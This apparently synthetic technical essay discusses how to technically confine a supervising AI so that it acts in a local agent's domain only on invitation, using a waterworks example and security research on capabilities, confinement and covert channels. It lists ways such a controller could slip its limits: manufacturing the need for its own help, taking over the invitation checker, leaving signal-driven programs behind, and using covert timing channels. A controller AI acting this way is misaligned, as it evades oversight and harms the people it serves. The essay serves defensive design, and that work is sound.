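# Technical Enforcement of Invitation-Only Authority for a Supervising AI

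## The rule, the parties and what a mechanism must prevent

Under invitation-only authority, a powerful supervising AI may act in the affairs of a person, an organisation or another AI system only when that party asks it to, and only in the way that party asked. Technical enforcement means building the computers, keys and records involved so that the supervisor cannot break this rule, whatever goals it develops. Most of the methods come from computer security, where engineers have worked since the 1960s on the similar problem of letting one program use another's resources without giving it access to all of them.

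The controller is the central supervising AI whose power the rule limits. A local agent is a person, organisation or AI system that may invite the controller into its domain, which consists of the data, devices, software and internal state that belong to it. If the local agent is an AI system, its internal state includes its memory, its settings and the learned parameters that shape its behaviour. An invitation is the local agent's permission for the controller to do stated things in the domain for a stated time. Under the rule, the controller may act in a domain, which includes reading anything in it, only with a valid invitation from that domain's local agent and only within the terms of that invitation.

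In a hypothetical town waterworks, a local AI agent reads the sensors, sets the pump speeds and doses the water with chlorine. A regional supervising AI watches over this plant and several dozen others, so it has encountered far more equipment faults than occur at any single plant. One morning pump 3 starts delivering the wrong dose, and the local agent cannot find the cause. It sends the regional AI an invitation to repair the dosing fault at pump 3 within two hours. The regional AI may now inspect and adjust the dosing at pump 3, but it may not touch pump 2, read the customers' billing records or return after the two hours are up. Without an invitation, the regional AI would have to leave pump 3 alone, even if it knew exactly what was wrong.

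### Permission and authority

To enforce the rule, the plant's computers could hold a list of what the controller may touch and refuse everything else, but this would not fully limit the effects the controller can cause. *Paradigm Regained* (2003), by the computer scientists Mark Miller and Jonathan Shapiro, explains why by distinguishing permission from authority. Permission is what a program may do directly to an object it can reach. Authority is every effect the program can cause, directly or through other programs.

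Their example concerns /etc/passwd, a file on Unix computers that lists the user accounts. Alice, a program, has permission to read the file, and Bob, another program, does not. But Alice may send messages to Bob, and she sends him copies of the text. Bob therefore gets to read the file's contents without any step breaking the system's rules. His authority depends on both the permissions (Alice may read the file and may talk to Bob) and Alice's behaviour as a go-between.

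An auditor can therefore work out what Bob could ever do in two ways. The cautious way is to assume that any program able to pass something along will do so, and to trace the connections outward from Bob. This reliably shows what Bob can't do, but for everything else it shows only that he might. The auditor can also find a tighter limit by studying how particular programs behave. For example, if Alice's code only ever tells Bob how many lines the file has, Bob can count the accounts but not read them. The tighter limit is only as good as the auditor's knowledge of the code. When the go-between is a learned AI system, engineers can't predict its behavior from its code with much confidence, so the cautious limit may be the only one worth relying on.

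Suppose that at the waterworks, the regional AI has no permission on pump 3, but the local agent's scheduling program automatically applies the regional AI's maintenance advice. The regional AI then has authority over pump 3 at all times, without an invitation, and an inspection of permissions would not reveal it. So the rule has to constrain authority, which is harder to measure than permission. The full extent of that authority may be larger still, because Miller and Shapiro deliberately leave out hidden channels that no designer meant for communication.

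They also show that the same job can need very different amounts of authority depending on how one asks for it. The Unix command "cp foo.txt bar.txt" gives the copying program two file names. To open whatever files the user might name, the program must run with the user's whole authority over the file system. The command "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt" has the same result, but the user's shell opens the two files and passes them to the copying program, which needs no other authority, although ordinary Unix systems still run it with the user's full authority. An invitation can work either way. The local agent might send the words "repair pump 3" along with a login for the entire plant, or it might hand over a connection that reaches only the dosing unit of pump 3. Such a connection is a capability, an unforgeable reference that both names an object and carries the right to use it.

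### What does the checking

Something at the plant has to check each invitation and admit or refuse the controller. The trusted computing base is the hardware and software that must work correctly for the rule to hold. At the waterworks it would include the processor, the core of the operating system, the program that checks invitations and whatever device stores the keys. A component belongs to the base if its failure would break the rule, even if it is badly written. Designers try to keep the base small because more code tends to mean more bugs.

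A cryptographic hash function H turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same input always gives the same output, and changing a single character of the input produces one that looks unrelated. Nobody knows a feasible way to find two different inputs x and y for which H(x) = H(y). A local agent that keeps only the hash of pump 3's control program can later tell whether the program has changed, but not what changed.

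A digital signature uses two keys, one the signer keeps secret and one the signer publishes. The signer computes a signature s from a message m and the secret key. Anyone with the public key can then check s against m, and the check succeeds only if somebody holding the secret key signed exactly that message. (In practice signers usually sign the hash H(m), which is shorter.) If the regional AI altered "two hours" to "twenty hours" in its invitation, the check would fail. A signature cannot establish that the signer wanted to sign, understood the message, or was the only one holding the key. If somebody extorts or tricks an invitation out of the local agent, the signature is still valid.

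### Why unable, and not merely unwilling

These mechanisms cost money and slow repairs, so a developer might prefer to train the controller to respect the rule, test it thoroughly and then rely on its good disposition. In practice, though, nobody can yet inspect such a disposition reliably, and retraining or an unfamiliar situation might change it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) sets out conditions for giving an AI system a governing role. One is that the governed can correct or shut down the system through a power that rests on technical guarantees as well as on law. Another is that using this power must not require greater abilities than its holders have. The second condition matters for invitations because a local agent that can keep the regional AI out only by out-arguing it has little real ability to refuse.

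Another objection to relying on good will would hold even if everyone knew the controller's intentions were excellent. It comes from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy that defines freedom as not living under another's power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the traditional example of slaves whose well-meaning master mostly leaves them alone. If freedom is only the absence of interference, these slaves have a good deal of it, which many people find hard to accept. Philip Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, uses the milder example of a person facing several open doors and a doorkeeper who can shut any of them at will. The person can walk through whichever door they like, but only because the doorkeeper lets them.

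Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this argument to superintelligent machines. He takes three conditions for domination from Pettit's earlier work: one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices that the other is in a position to make. A party can therefore dominate without actually interfering. Sparrow rejects the reply that a friendly AI's power would not be arbitrary because it would interfere only in people's interests. He argues that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, and that power is compatible with freedom only when those subject to it could resist it. If the AI consulted people first and merely carried out their wishes, its power would be responsive to reasons but not, in Sparrow's phrase, "hostage to reason", because nothing would check it if people remained unconvinced.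 Even if its makers could guarantee that it would never want to do harm, it could still do harm if it wanted to. Sparrow concludes that people would be free only if the machine were incapable of doing that harm.

By this argument, a regional AI with standing access to every plant dominates all of them, even if it has waited for an invitation every time for ten years. The rule offers a way to avoid this domination while still letting the controller help. For Pettit, a hindrance does not count against a person's freedom if it is subject to that person's own will. A repair meets that description if the local agent asked for it, set its limits and can call it off, even if it involves shutting down half the plant.

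Sparrow does not propose locks. He thinks people should reconsider AI research altogether, partly because writers on superintelligence assume that such a system would defeat any attempt to limit its power. The "could not" he discusses is a design that prevents the machine from ever forming the wrong desire, and he doubts that anyone could achieve it. Technical enforcement restricts the controller's means and leaves its desires alone, so it meets his argument only for controllers that cannot break the locks. Pettit, however, treats domination as a matter of degree, which depends partly on how difficult and dangerous interference would be for whoever interferes. By that standard, a mechanism that makes uninvited entry slow and certain to be discovered is worth having even if it does not make entry impossible.

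When the local agent is a machine, there is also a question of whose freedom is at stake. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that if an AI agent were the kind of being that non-domination protects, humans' own power to veto its actions would be objectionable on the same premise. The paper leaves the matter open. The waterworks example does not depend on an answer, because the townspeople make their choices about their water through the local agent, so power over the agent is power over them.

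Defenders of benevolent supervision have several replies. One is to reject the republican idea of freedom. *Digital Domination* (2025) favours that idea, but lists Carter among those who argue for freedom as non-interference instead. On their view, a supervisor that never intervenes takes away no freedom.

Others accept that supervision takes away some freedom but argue that the loss is justified. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, defend the God Machine, a hypothetical computer that monitors everyone's mental states and changes a person's mind only when that person is about to commit something like murder, torture or rape. It would allow petty theft. They hold that the freedom to commit atrocities has almost no value compared with the harm to victims. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, reports the republican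 reply that even people the machine never stops lack a valuable freedom, just as a kind owner's slave does. But Pugh also presses these critics to explain why that freedom should outweigh preventing serious harm, and finds that only one of them, Michael Hauskeller, has tried.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, gives the most direct answer to Sparrow. A perfectly good God could also interfere at will, so if Sparrow's argument counts against a friendly AI, it counts equally against God, and anyone who would welcome such a God must reject one of the argument's premises. Luck rejects the premise that people should want to be completely free. He imagines a decadent future humanity that sets out to destroy every alien civilisation it fears. Only an AI able to act against human interests would step in, and Luck prefers that kind of AI. He recommends "optimal" freedom, meaning as much freedom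 as possible without ruling out interference for the right reasons. Parents have this kind of power over their children, and removing it would deprive the children of care and intimacy.

These replies are most persuasive when a refusal endangers third parties. If pump 3 is poisoning the town and the local agent will not ask for help, a rule that keeps the regional AI out looks hard to defend. This is the reason for adding an emergency exception, which lets the controller enter without an invitation in stated circumstances. But as a general case for relying on good will, the replies assume what is in doubt. Luck admits to not being very confident that a friendly super-AI would be the right kind of agent to hold such power. Persson and Savulescu would have an elected assembly review their machine, but the machine would also stop the assembly from ever permitting the killing or torture of innocent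 people. That limit may well be a good one, but it lets the machine overrule its reviewers on those questions. Until someone can verify a controller's disposition, the case for making it unable to enter uninvited seems stronger, even though this would allow some harms that the controller could have prevented.

### Five ways the rule can fail

1. Acting without an invitation. The regional AI changes the dose at pump 3 although nobody asked. A mechanism must close every route into the domain, including routes through other programs, unless the controller presents a valid invitation.

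2. Exceeding an invitation. The regional AI repairs pump 3 and then reprograms pump 2, or is still at work in the third hour. A mechanism must tie each invitation to particular objects, actions and an end time, and must cut off access at those limits without relying on the controller to stop.

3. Inducing an invitation. The regional AI feeds the plant false sensor readings, or threatens to hold back spare parts, until the local agent asks for help. A mechanism must keep the controller from manufacturing the need for its own help, or else give the local agent evidence and advisers that the controller cannot influence.

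4. Controlling the machine that checks invitations. The regional AI administers the plant's servers and can replace the checking program with one that always answers yes. A mechanism must put the trusted computing base out of the controller's reach and let the local agent verify which software is running there.

5. Leaving changes behind. The two hours are over, but a new program on pump 3 still takes instructions from the regional AI. A mechanism must let the local agent compare its domain before and after the visit and undo whatever the invitation did not cover.

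One failure can lead to another. For example, the regional AI could use a legitimate repair on Monday to change the local agent's settings so that the agent asks for help more readily. The agent's invitation on Tuesday would still be correctly signed and properly limited, so the checking program would accept it.

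## From 1966: capabilities and what can be proved about who gains access

The waterworks' designers can decide which rights each program starts with. Whether the regional AI stays out after that depends on how rights pass between programs, which computer scientists have studied since the first multi-user computers.

According to *Early Capability Architectures*, a history of such designs, the word "capability" dates from 1966, when Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT described a hypothetical operating system for shared computers. In their design, each running computation has a list of capabilities, or C-list. Each entry points to one thing, such as a block of memory or an input device, and specifies what the computation may do with it. The program never handles an entry directly, but refers to it by number. If it tries to read item 4, for example, the operating system looks up item 4 in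 that program's list. The attempt fails if there is no item 4 or the entry doesn't allow reading.

A program can't forge such a capability because the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, keeps the lists in memory that ordinary programs can't write to. The program can send any number, but the number only selects an entry from the program's own list. If the controller sends 4, it gets item 4 in its own list, which is different from item 4 in the local agent's list. By contrast, anyone who guesses or copies a password can use it.

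### The same rights, stored two ways

Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, describes most protection schemes of the time as versions of one table, the access matrix. It has a row for each program and a column for each thing that needs protecting, and each cell lists what that program may do with that thing. Part of the matrix for the waterworks might look like this:

| | Valve 3 | Dosing log |
|---|---|---|
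| Local agent | own, open | own, read, write |
| Scheduler | open | read |
| Controller | (nothing) | read |

Most cells in a real matrix are empty, so systems store it in pieces. One way is to keep each column with its object. Valve 3 then has an access control list containing the local agent and the scheduler, and whatever guards the valve checks each requester's name against the list. The other way is to keep each row with its program. The scheduler then has a capability list with one entry for opening valve 3 and one for reading the log, and holding an entry is enough to prove that it may take that action.

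Both arrangements depend on something that programs can't fake, which for access lists is the requester's identity. In Lampson's idealised system, the operating system puts the sender's number at the front of every message, so one program cannot pose as another. Even then, a guard that checks only the requester's identity can be fooled if the controller tricks the scheduler into using the scheduler's own rights on the controller's behalf, a failure known as the confused deputy.

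Lampson also gives rules for changing the matrix. The owner of an object may add rights to that object in any row. A program may copy a right to another program if the right carries a mark called the copy flag. Without this restriction, nobody could stop a subordinate program, perhaps one still full of bugs, from giving access away. If the scheduler's right to open valve 3 carried the flag, the scheduler could copy that right to the controller without the local agent's consent. So the empty cell in the controller's row shows that the controller can't open the valve now, but not that it can't gain the right later.

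### Can the controller ever open the valve?

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, turned this into a mathematical question. Their model has a finite set of rights and a finite set of commands. A command tests whether certain rights are present in certain cells. If they all are, it carries out a fixed series of steps, each of which enters a right, deletes a right, or creates or destroys a program or an object. In this notation a crude invitation at the waterworks would be:

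```
command INVITE(host, guest, device)
  if own in (host, device)
  then enter open into (guest, device)
```

A starting matrix is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can enter that right in a cell that lacked it. Taken literally, this definition makes the waterworks unsafe from the start, because the local agent can always run INVITE. Harrison and colleagues therefore recommend deleting any program trusted not to give the right away from the matrix before testing for safety. With the local agent deleted, the question is whether the remaining programs could get the right to the controller among themselves.

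They proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question correctly for every protection system and every starting matrix. The proof uses Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time, by following a finite table of rules. No algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach a given final state. Harrison and colleagues show how to build a protection system that imitates any Turing machine:

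1. Each tape cell visited so far becomes a program in the matrix. Program 1 owns program 2, program 2 owns program 3 and so on, which keeps the cells in order.
2. If cell 2 contains the symbol X, program 2 holds a right called X over itself.
3. If the machine is in state q and is reading cell 2, program 2 also holds a right called q over itself.
4. Each rule of the machine becomes a command. Suppose the rule is "in state q, reading X, write Y, move left and go to state p". The command checks that program 1 owns program 2 and that program 2 holds q and X. It then deletes q and X, gives Y to program 2 and gives p to program 1.
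5. When the machine moves past the last cell, the command creates a new program to stand for the next one.

At most one command can run at any point, so the matrix goes through the same steps as the machine. The right named after the final state appears in the matrix if and only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could always decide safety could therefore also decide whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible.

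The theorem rules out a general method, and Harrison and colleagues add that for some individual systems no algorithm can handle every starting matrix. It may still be possible to prove that one particular waterworks, with its own commands and starting rights, is safe. They compare the situation to that of grammars. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but one can still write a grammar for a programming language and prove that it is unambiguous.

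The question is decidable for a real computer, because its memory is finite and it can't create programs forever. But Harrison and colleagues show that even with no creation at all, the problem is as hard as any that a computer can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory, which probably means that the time needed grows exponentially. They also found an algorithm for systems in which every command performs a single step, but they consider such systems unrealistic. A command could not, for example, both create a file and record who owns it. *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a set of lecture slides from Purdue University, notes that safety remains undecidable even if rights can't be deleted.

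The waterworks question is narrower than the one in the theorem, because it names one program, one device and one right. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li prove that this version is also undecidable. Earlier papers had asserted this, but as far as they know, nobody had proved it. They also found that the 1976 definition counts it as a leak when a program loses a right and later regains it. They think it more sensible to ask whether a program can gain a right it lacked at the start, which is also what the local agent would need to know about the controller.

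### A system that can be checked

In the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, studied one specific system, now called the take-grant model, instead of asking about all possible systems. They observed that simple-looking protection rules can interact in very complex ways, so informal arguments miss things an attacker can use. According to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, the time needed to decide the question for this model grows only in proportion to the size of the system.

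Bishop, in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, sets out the model as a graph. Its points are either active, like programs, or passive, like files. An arrow from one point to another carries the rights that the first has over the second. Two of these rights, take and grant, govern how the others spread, and active points can apply four rules:

- Take: if A has the take right over B, A may acquire any right that B holds over something else.
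- Grant: if A has the grant right over B, A may give B any right that A holds over something else.
- Create: A may make a new point and give itself any rights over it.
- Remove: A may give up rights it holds.

Suppose that the scheduler has the right to open valve 3 and also has the take right over the controller. The controller has no rights over anything. A designer might think this harmless, or even prudent, because the only take right lets the plant draw on the controller and not the reverse. But the following sequence is legal:

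1. The controller creates an empty folder and gives itself take and grant rights over it.
2. The scheduler uses its take right over the controller to acquire the grant right over the folder.
3. The scheduler grants the folder the right to open valve 3.
4. The controller takes that right from the folder.

Two active programs that cooperate can therefore pass rights in either direction along a take or grant arrow. Passive objects are more restrictive. If the scheduler can grant to a shared file and the controller can take from it, rights can pass from the scheduler to the controller. If both can only take from the file, neither can put a right in it, so no rights can pass between them through the file.

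By the theorem, the controller can acquire the right to open the valve if and only if something already holds that right and a chain of take and grant arrows of the permitted shapes links that holder to the controller. An algorithm can look for such a chain in the initial graph. It doesn't have to follow what programs might create later, because a new point begins with a connection only to its creator. The new point can help move rights along an existing chain, as the folder did, but it can't join two parts of the graph that had no chain between them. If the designer removes the scheduler's take right over the controller in this small graph, the controller can never acquire the right to open the valve, whatever either program does.

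A positive answer means only that the right could be transferred if every program along the chain cooperated. In the example, the scheduler has to carry out two of the four steps. An auditor could mark the local agent as passive to find out what could happen without its cooperation. This seems safer here than deleting it, since a program with take rights over the local agent could still take the rights that agent holds. The model also treats information separately from rights. Under Bishop's rules for information, a file that one program can write and another can read is enough to pass information from the first to the second.

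### Programs written to enforce a policy

Miller and Shapiro, whose distinction between permission and authority applies here, think that people often misunderstand the 1976 theorem. In their view, it shows that it is possible, and indeed "depressingly easy", to design update rules for which the safety question is undecidable, but not that every set of rules has this defect. They count at least three protection systems for which researchers have shown the question to be decidable. Harrison and colleagues would probably agree, since they concluded that people verifying operating systems should work on restricted or individual cases. For an invitation system, the practical lesson is to choose the rules for passing on rights so that someone can check their consequences, before building anything on them.

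Miller and Shapiro also object that a cautious auditor, who looks only at the connections, overlooks programs written solely to enforce a policy. The auditor can therefore declare a policy impossible when a few lines of code would enforce it.

Miller and Shapiro's main example shows how a capability system can let one program send data to another while preventing any flow back. A 1984 paper by Boebert had led others to claim that this was impossible, since a program able to send messages could also send a capability, which the two programs could use to build a return channel. The example uses a tiny program that stores a single number. One part accepts a whole number and stores it, and the other part reads it out. The sender gets access only to the first part and the receiver only to the second. An auditor looking at the connections alone would have to assume that the tiny program might pass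 a capability across, but its code shows that it can't, because it accepts only whole numbers. The waterworks could use the same device to send pump readings to the regional AI without also giving it a way in.

This kind of argument works because the program is short and its behaviour is fixed, which is not true of a learned AI system. Designers of an invitation system should therefore put the checking in small programs like this one, and assume that both the controller and the local agent's more sophisticated software will behave as badly as they can.

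### Only connectivity begets connectivity

The object-capability model, which Miller and Shapiro trace to Dennis and Van Horn, drops the distinction between programs and the things they use. Everything is an object, and apart from plain data and a few built-in devices, an object consists of code and the references it holds. The rules are:

1. A reference picks out an object and also carries the permission and the means to use it. There is no separate list to consult.
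2. An object can affect the world outside itself only by sending messages to objects to which it holds references.
3. A message may include references, but only ones that the sender already holds. The receiver then holds them too.
4. An object that creates another supplies its code and its first references, again only from those it already holds. The creator receives the only reference to the new object.

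The controller's region is the controller together with everything it can reach by following references. By definition, nothing in the region holds a reference to anything outside it. A message sent from within the region must go to something in the region (rule 2) and can carry only references to things in the region (rule 3). A new object created there starts with references only to things in the region (rule 4). No action within the region can therefore produce a reference that leads out of it, and the same argument applies again after each action. Miller and Shapiro summarise this as "only connectivity begets connectivity".

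If valve 3 is outside the controller's region, the controller can't make a path to it, however intelligent it is. Only something outside the region that holds references to both the valve and something in the controller's region can make that path. The local agent might be the only such object. It could invite the controller by sending it a reference to the dosing unit of pump 3. This is a much stronger guarantee than a rule that the controller must consult before acting, because it doesn't depend on the controller's obedience.

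But the guarantee does not apply if the controller already holds a reference to the local agent so that it can report a fault it has noticed elsewhere. The local agent and everything it can reach are then already in the controller's region, so the connectivity rule gives only a "maybe", and the valve's safety depends on how the local agent responds to messages. The same is true after the first invitation, unless the local agent can withdraw the reference it issued. To keep the full guarantee, a designer would have to have only the local agent start conversations, or else restrict incoming messages to plain data, which the controller could still use to persuade the local agent.

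The derivation also assumes that references spread only by the four rules. C++ breaks this assumption because it lets a program turn an ordinary number into a pointer, and so forge a reference to any address. Java doesn't allow this, but two Java objects with no references to each other can still communicate by changing a variable that belongs to a whole class of objects. Miller and Shapiro therefore exclude shared changeable state of this kind, along with any direct access to another object's private state. The loader, which turns code into running objects, must also refuse or contain code that would break the rules. All of this depends on the base system being correct, so the correctness of small capability kernels such as seL4 is very important. A bug in the kernel could give the controller a reference that no object sent it.

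Even a perfect base system covers only the connections inside it. Miller and Shapiro's model leaves out hidden channels and treats devices as links to an outside world it does not describe. If the plant and the regional AI each have a network card, the graph of references inside either machine does not show what passes between the cards. The two machines also share no kernel that could hold capabilities for them, so an invitation has to cross the network as data. In the model, data is protected only by being hard to guess, so a program that can work out a secret key has the key. Miller and Shapiro therefore claim somewhat weaker properties for the version of their system that uses cryptography to pass references between machines.

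The rule also takes the initial connections as given. If a contractor left the regional AI a reference to the plant's maintenance port during installation, the controller has had a path from the start, and the proof would not remove it.

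## From 1973: confinement, covert channels and influence from outside

Capability rules limit which references a program can obtain, but a program can sometimes pass on information, or affect another program, without holding a reference to that program. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data and be sure that it would not send the data to the program's owner. He called this the confinement problem. He pointed out that a customer can show wrong results as evidence and demand compensation, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

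Suppose the company that runs the regional AI rents a demand-forecasting program to the waterworks. The program needs the customers' usage records, which the regional AI is not allowed to read. Lampson listed several ways such a program could leak them. It could keep the records and return them when its owner next called it, or write them to a file that its owner can read. It could encode a few bits in its bill, which the owner has to see. It could also make the computer alternately busy and idle, so that an outside program could recover a message by measuring how fast its own work ran.

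One of his examples needs only a file that the forecasting program may read and its owner may write. Many systems refuse to open a file for writing while another program is reading it. The forecasting program can therefore signal "yes" by opening the file and "no" by closing it, and the owner can tell which by trying to write to the file.

Lampson sorted these leaks into three kinds. Storage channels are places one program can write to and another can read. Legitimate channels are outputs the program needs for its work, such as the bill. Covert channels are "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the program's effect on the computer's speed. Later writers often call hidden storage channels covert too.

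Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would stop the leaks, but Lampson thought this impractical, because even waiting for a disk involves the operating system. He instead required every program it calls to be either trusted or confined itself. For the channels that remain, he proposed masking, in which the customer decides what goes into them. For example, the customer could work out the bill from published prices, and the owner could accept or refuse the job. The operating system could also hold the program to a specified pace by adding delays or pointless disk operations. He expected this to use a lot of computing resources and suggested limiting the capacity of covert channels as a less demanding option.

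According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing covert channels would slow the system unreasonably. A possible remedy was to show each program a virtual clock that depends only on its own activity, although its users could still look at a clock on the wall.

### From leaks to influence

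Lampson's question is about what gets out of a program. The invitation rule covers this, since the controller may not read a domain uninvited, but it also covers what gets in. Each kind of channel works in both directions:

| Channel | Information leaving the plant | Influence entering the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | A plant program saves billing records where the controller can read them | The controller edits a settings file that the plant's scheduler loads |
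| Legitimate | A fault report contains more detail than the repair needs | The controller's demand forecast is deliberately too high |
| Covert | A plant program varies its load on a shared server | The controller overloads the shared server, which delays dosing |

Most leaks require a program inside the plant to cooperate, or at least malfunction. Influencing the plant from outside can be easier, because an overloaded server delays the dosing program even if no program in the plant is listening for a signal.

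In 1977, Kenneth Biba proposed a model that restricts influence by giving every program and object an integrity level, i. Program s may change object o only if i(s) ≥ i(o), and may read it only if i(o) ≥ i(s). If the plant's software and settings have level 2 and the controller has level 1, the controller can't change the dosing settings. It can't use a go-between either, because a level 2 program may not read anything the controller has written, and a level 1 program may not write to the settings.

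These levels do not stop the controller from reading the plant's data, so the designers would need separate restrictions for that. The levels do, however, stop the local agent from reading the controller's warnings. Biba described a variant in which a program may read less trustworthy material but then drops to that material's level, so a local agent that read one warning would lose the right to adjust its own pumps. Fixed levels are therefore too crude for invitations, which should allow particular actions for a limited time.

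Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer offered a more flexible definition in 1982. Instead of listing permitted reads and writes, they compared two histories of the whole system. Let w be a sequence of commands by everyone involved, and let purge(w) be the same sequence without the controller's commands. Let view(w) be everything the plant observes after w, including the state of its own devices. The controller does not interfere with the plant if, for every possible w,

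```
view(w) = view(purge(w))
```

This property is called noninterference. Goguen and Meseguer also allowed conditional versions, and an invitation is a natural condition. Purge then removes only the commands that no valid invitation covered when the controller issued them. Suppose the controller changes the speed of pump 2, the local agent then invites it to repair pump 3, and it adjusts the dose there. Purging removes the speed change and keeps the invitation and the dose adjustment. If pump 2's final speed differs between the full and purged histories, the controller has broken the rule. To cover uninvited reading, the designers would add a matching equation that compares what the controller observes with and without the plant's private activity.

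The equation does not require anyone to list the channels first. If the controller slows the dosing program through a shared server, the two histories differ, as long as the model includes time. If the controller feeds the plant false sensor readings until the local agent asks for help, the histories also differ, because those readings are part of what the plant observes. But the proof covers only what is in the model. If the model leaves out time, designers can prove noninterference for a system that has a fast timing channel.

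The simple purge also fails on ordinary repairs. The controller might write a repair program on its own computers on Monday and install it by invitation on Tuesday. The purge deletes Monday's work but keeps Tuesday's installation, so the histories differ even though nobody did anything wrong. Later definitions, known as intransitive noninterference, keep earlier actions whose effects arrive only by a permitted route. John Rushby gave a well-known version in 1992. These definitions also allow anything the controller prepared beforehand to come in with the repair, so the invitation has to be narrow.

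### Boebert's objection

Many researchers believed that capability systems could not enforce a one-way rule of this kind. Their main authority was the 1984 paper by Earl Boebert. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, reconstruct his argument using two levels of secrecy, between which information may flow only upwards. Alice works at the lower level, which has a block of memory called Low. Bob works at the upper level, which has a block called High. Alice may read and write Low, and Bob may read Low but not write to it. The attack has three steps:

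1. Alice stores her capability for writing to Low inside Low itself.
2. Bob reads Low, finds the capability and takes a copy.
3. Bob reads a secret from High and uses the copied capability to write it into Low, where Alice can read it.

The attack succeeds only if permission to read data also lets Bob pick up capabilities. Miller and colleagues reply that nearly all capability systems separate these permissions. The kernel treats reading a number and fetching a capability as separate operations that need different rights. If nobody receives a right to move capabilities between levels, Bob can read every number in Low but never obtain the right to write there. The small number-passing program that Miller and Shapiro use gives the same protection in a different way.

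Miller and colleagues accept Boebert's conclusion for systems that can't distinguish transferring a capability from transferring data. In some designs a capability is a string of bits, like a password, so anyone who can send data can send it. Invitations sent over a network work this way, so the plant would also need to check who is using them.

### Sealed programs in KeyKOS and EROS

KeyKOS, an operating system in commercial use from 1983, had a practical way to confine programs. Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues, in *Security in KeyKOS*, call capabilities keys and describe a trusted component called a factory, which produces running copies of a program. According to Hardy (1986), in *Computer security system*, a patent on the method, the builder installs the program and seals the factory, and from then on holds only a key for requesting copies. For the rented forecasting program, the procedure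 would be:

1. The regional AI's company installs the program in a factory and seals it.
2. The company gives the plant a key to the factory, and the plant submits this key to a trusted factory of its own for checking.
3. The check examines the keys that each new copy would start with. It passes keys that allow only reading, if anything fetched through them is also read-only. Most other keys to outside objects count as "holes", and the plant can refuse a program that has any.
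4. If the program passes, the factory builds a copy in memory that the plant supplies, and the plant gets the key to it. The copy has no key that leads back to the company.

The plant can do all this without reading the program's code or predicting its behaviour, so the method would also suit a learned AI system. Miller and Shapiro compare the method to buying a pocket calculator from a manufacturer the buyer doesn't trust. The buyer may worry about wrong answers, but can see that no wires come out of the box.

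The check works only for a program that starts afresh under the customer's control. A service that is already running may have connections that the customer can't see, so the plant can't use the check to confine the regional AI itself. It could instead ask the regional AI to send a repair program, and run that program with a single key to the dosing unit of pump 3. This seems safer than a live connection for a routine fault, but it may be less useful for an unusual one, because the regional AI couldn't observe the repair and adapt it.

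The University of New South Wales' *Advanced Operating Systems* (2002), a set of course notes, describes EROS as a redesign of KeyKOS. In EROS, a component called the constructor does the factory's job. *confinement with endogenous verification* (Shapiro, 2005) explains that the system can check, when a new program starts, whether it will be confined. In 2000, Shapiro and Samuel Weber published a mathematical proof that this kind of test is sufficient. In their model of a broad class of capability systems, including EROS, a program that passes a few checks on its starting capabilities stays confined whatever it does afterwards. Their proof covers the design, not the kernel's code. *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, by Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, later gave a machine-checked proof for the seL4 kernel that includes an upper limit on what programs can write.

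None of this confines information completely. Brunswick (2005), in a reply under the same title, quotes Shapiro's view that a system can confine authority absolutely but not data, because of covert channels. A covert channel carries only bits, so it can't transfer a kernel-protected capability. But a program that already holds a capability can act as a proxy for somebody who sends it signals. For example, the repair program at pump 3 might secretly take instructions from the regional AI by noticing delays on a shared server. The regional AI could still do only what the repair program's single key allows, and only until the local agent shuts the program down.

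### How much a covert channel can carry

If designers can't close a covert channel, they can measure how much information it can carry. Suppose that a program in the plant makes a shared server either busy or idle in each 10-millisecond interval. A program outside tries to tell which, and is wrong 10% of the time. The sender transmits 100 symbols a second, but the receiver gets fewer than 90 reliable bits a second because it can't tell which symbols are wrong. The sender has to add redundancy so that the receiver can correct the errors.

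Claude Shannon's theory of communication gives the highest rate at which the message can still get through reliably. With R symbols a second and an error probability p, and assuming that errors are independent and equally likely for both symbols, the capacity is:

```
C = R × [1 − H(p)]
H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)
```

For p = 0.1, H(p) is about 0.469, so the capacity is 100 × 0.531, or about 53 bits a second. At that rate, a 256-bit secret key leaks in about five seconds. Adding noise reduces the capacity, but the error rate has to rise to about 44%, close to pure guessing, before the capacity falls to one bit a second.

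The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* of the 1980s, usually called the Orange Book, treated more than 100 bits a second as a high rate for a covert channel, partly because many older terminals ran at about that speed. It considered less than one bit a second acceptable in most settings, and recommended that systems be able to record the use of any channel faster than one bit in ten seconds. The channel in the example falls between the high and acceptable rates.

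These thresholds suit an organisation that fears losing large numbers of documents, but a waterworks has more reason to worry about small messages. The 256-bit key leaks in just over four minutes at one bit a second, and in about 43 minutes at one bit every ten seconds. A single bit could be enough to influence the plant if a program the controller left there treats it as the signal to stop dosing. Reducing capacity therefore protects large databases better than it protects keys or pumps. To block a one-bit instruction, the plant mainly has to keep the controller's programs away from anything important.

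### Timing and shared hardware

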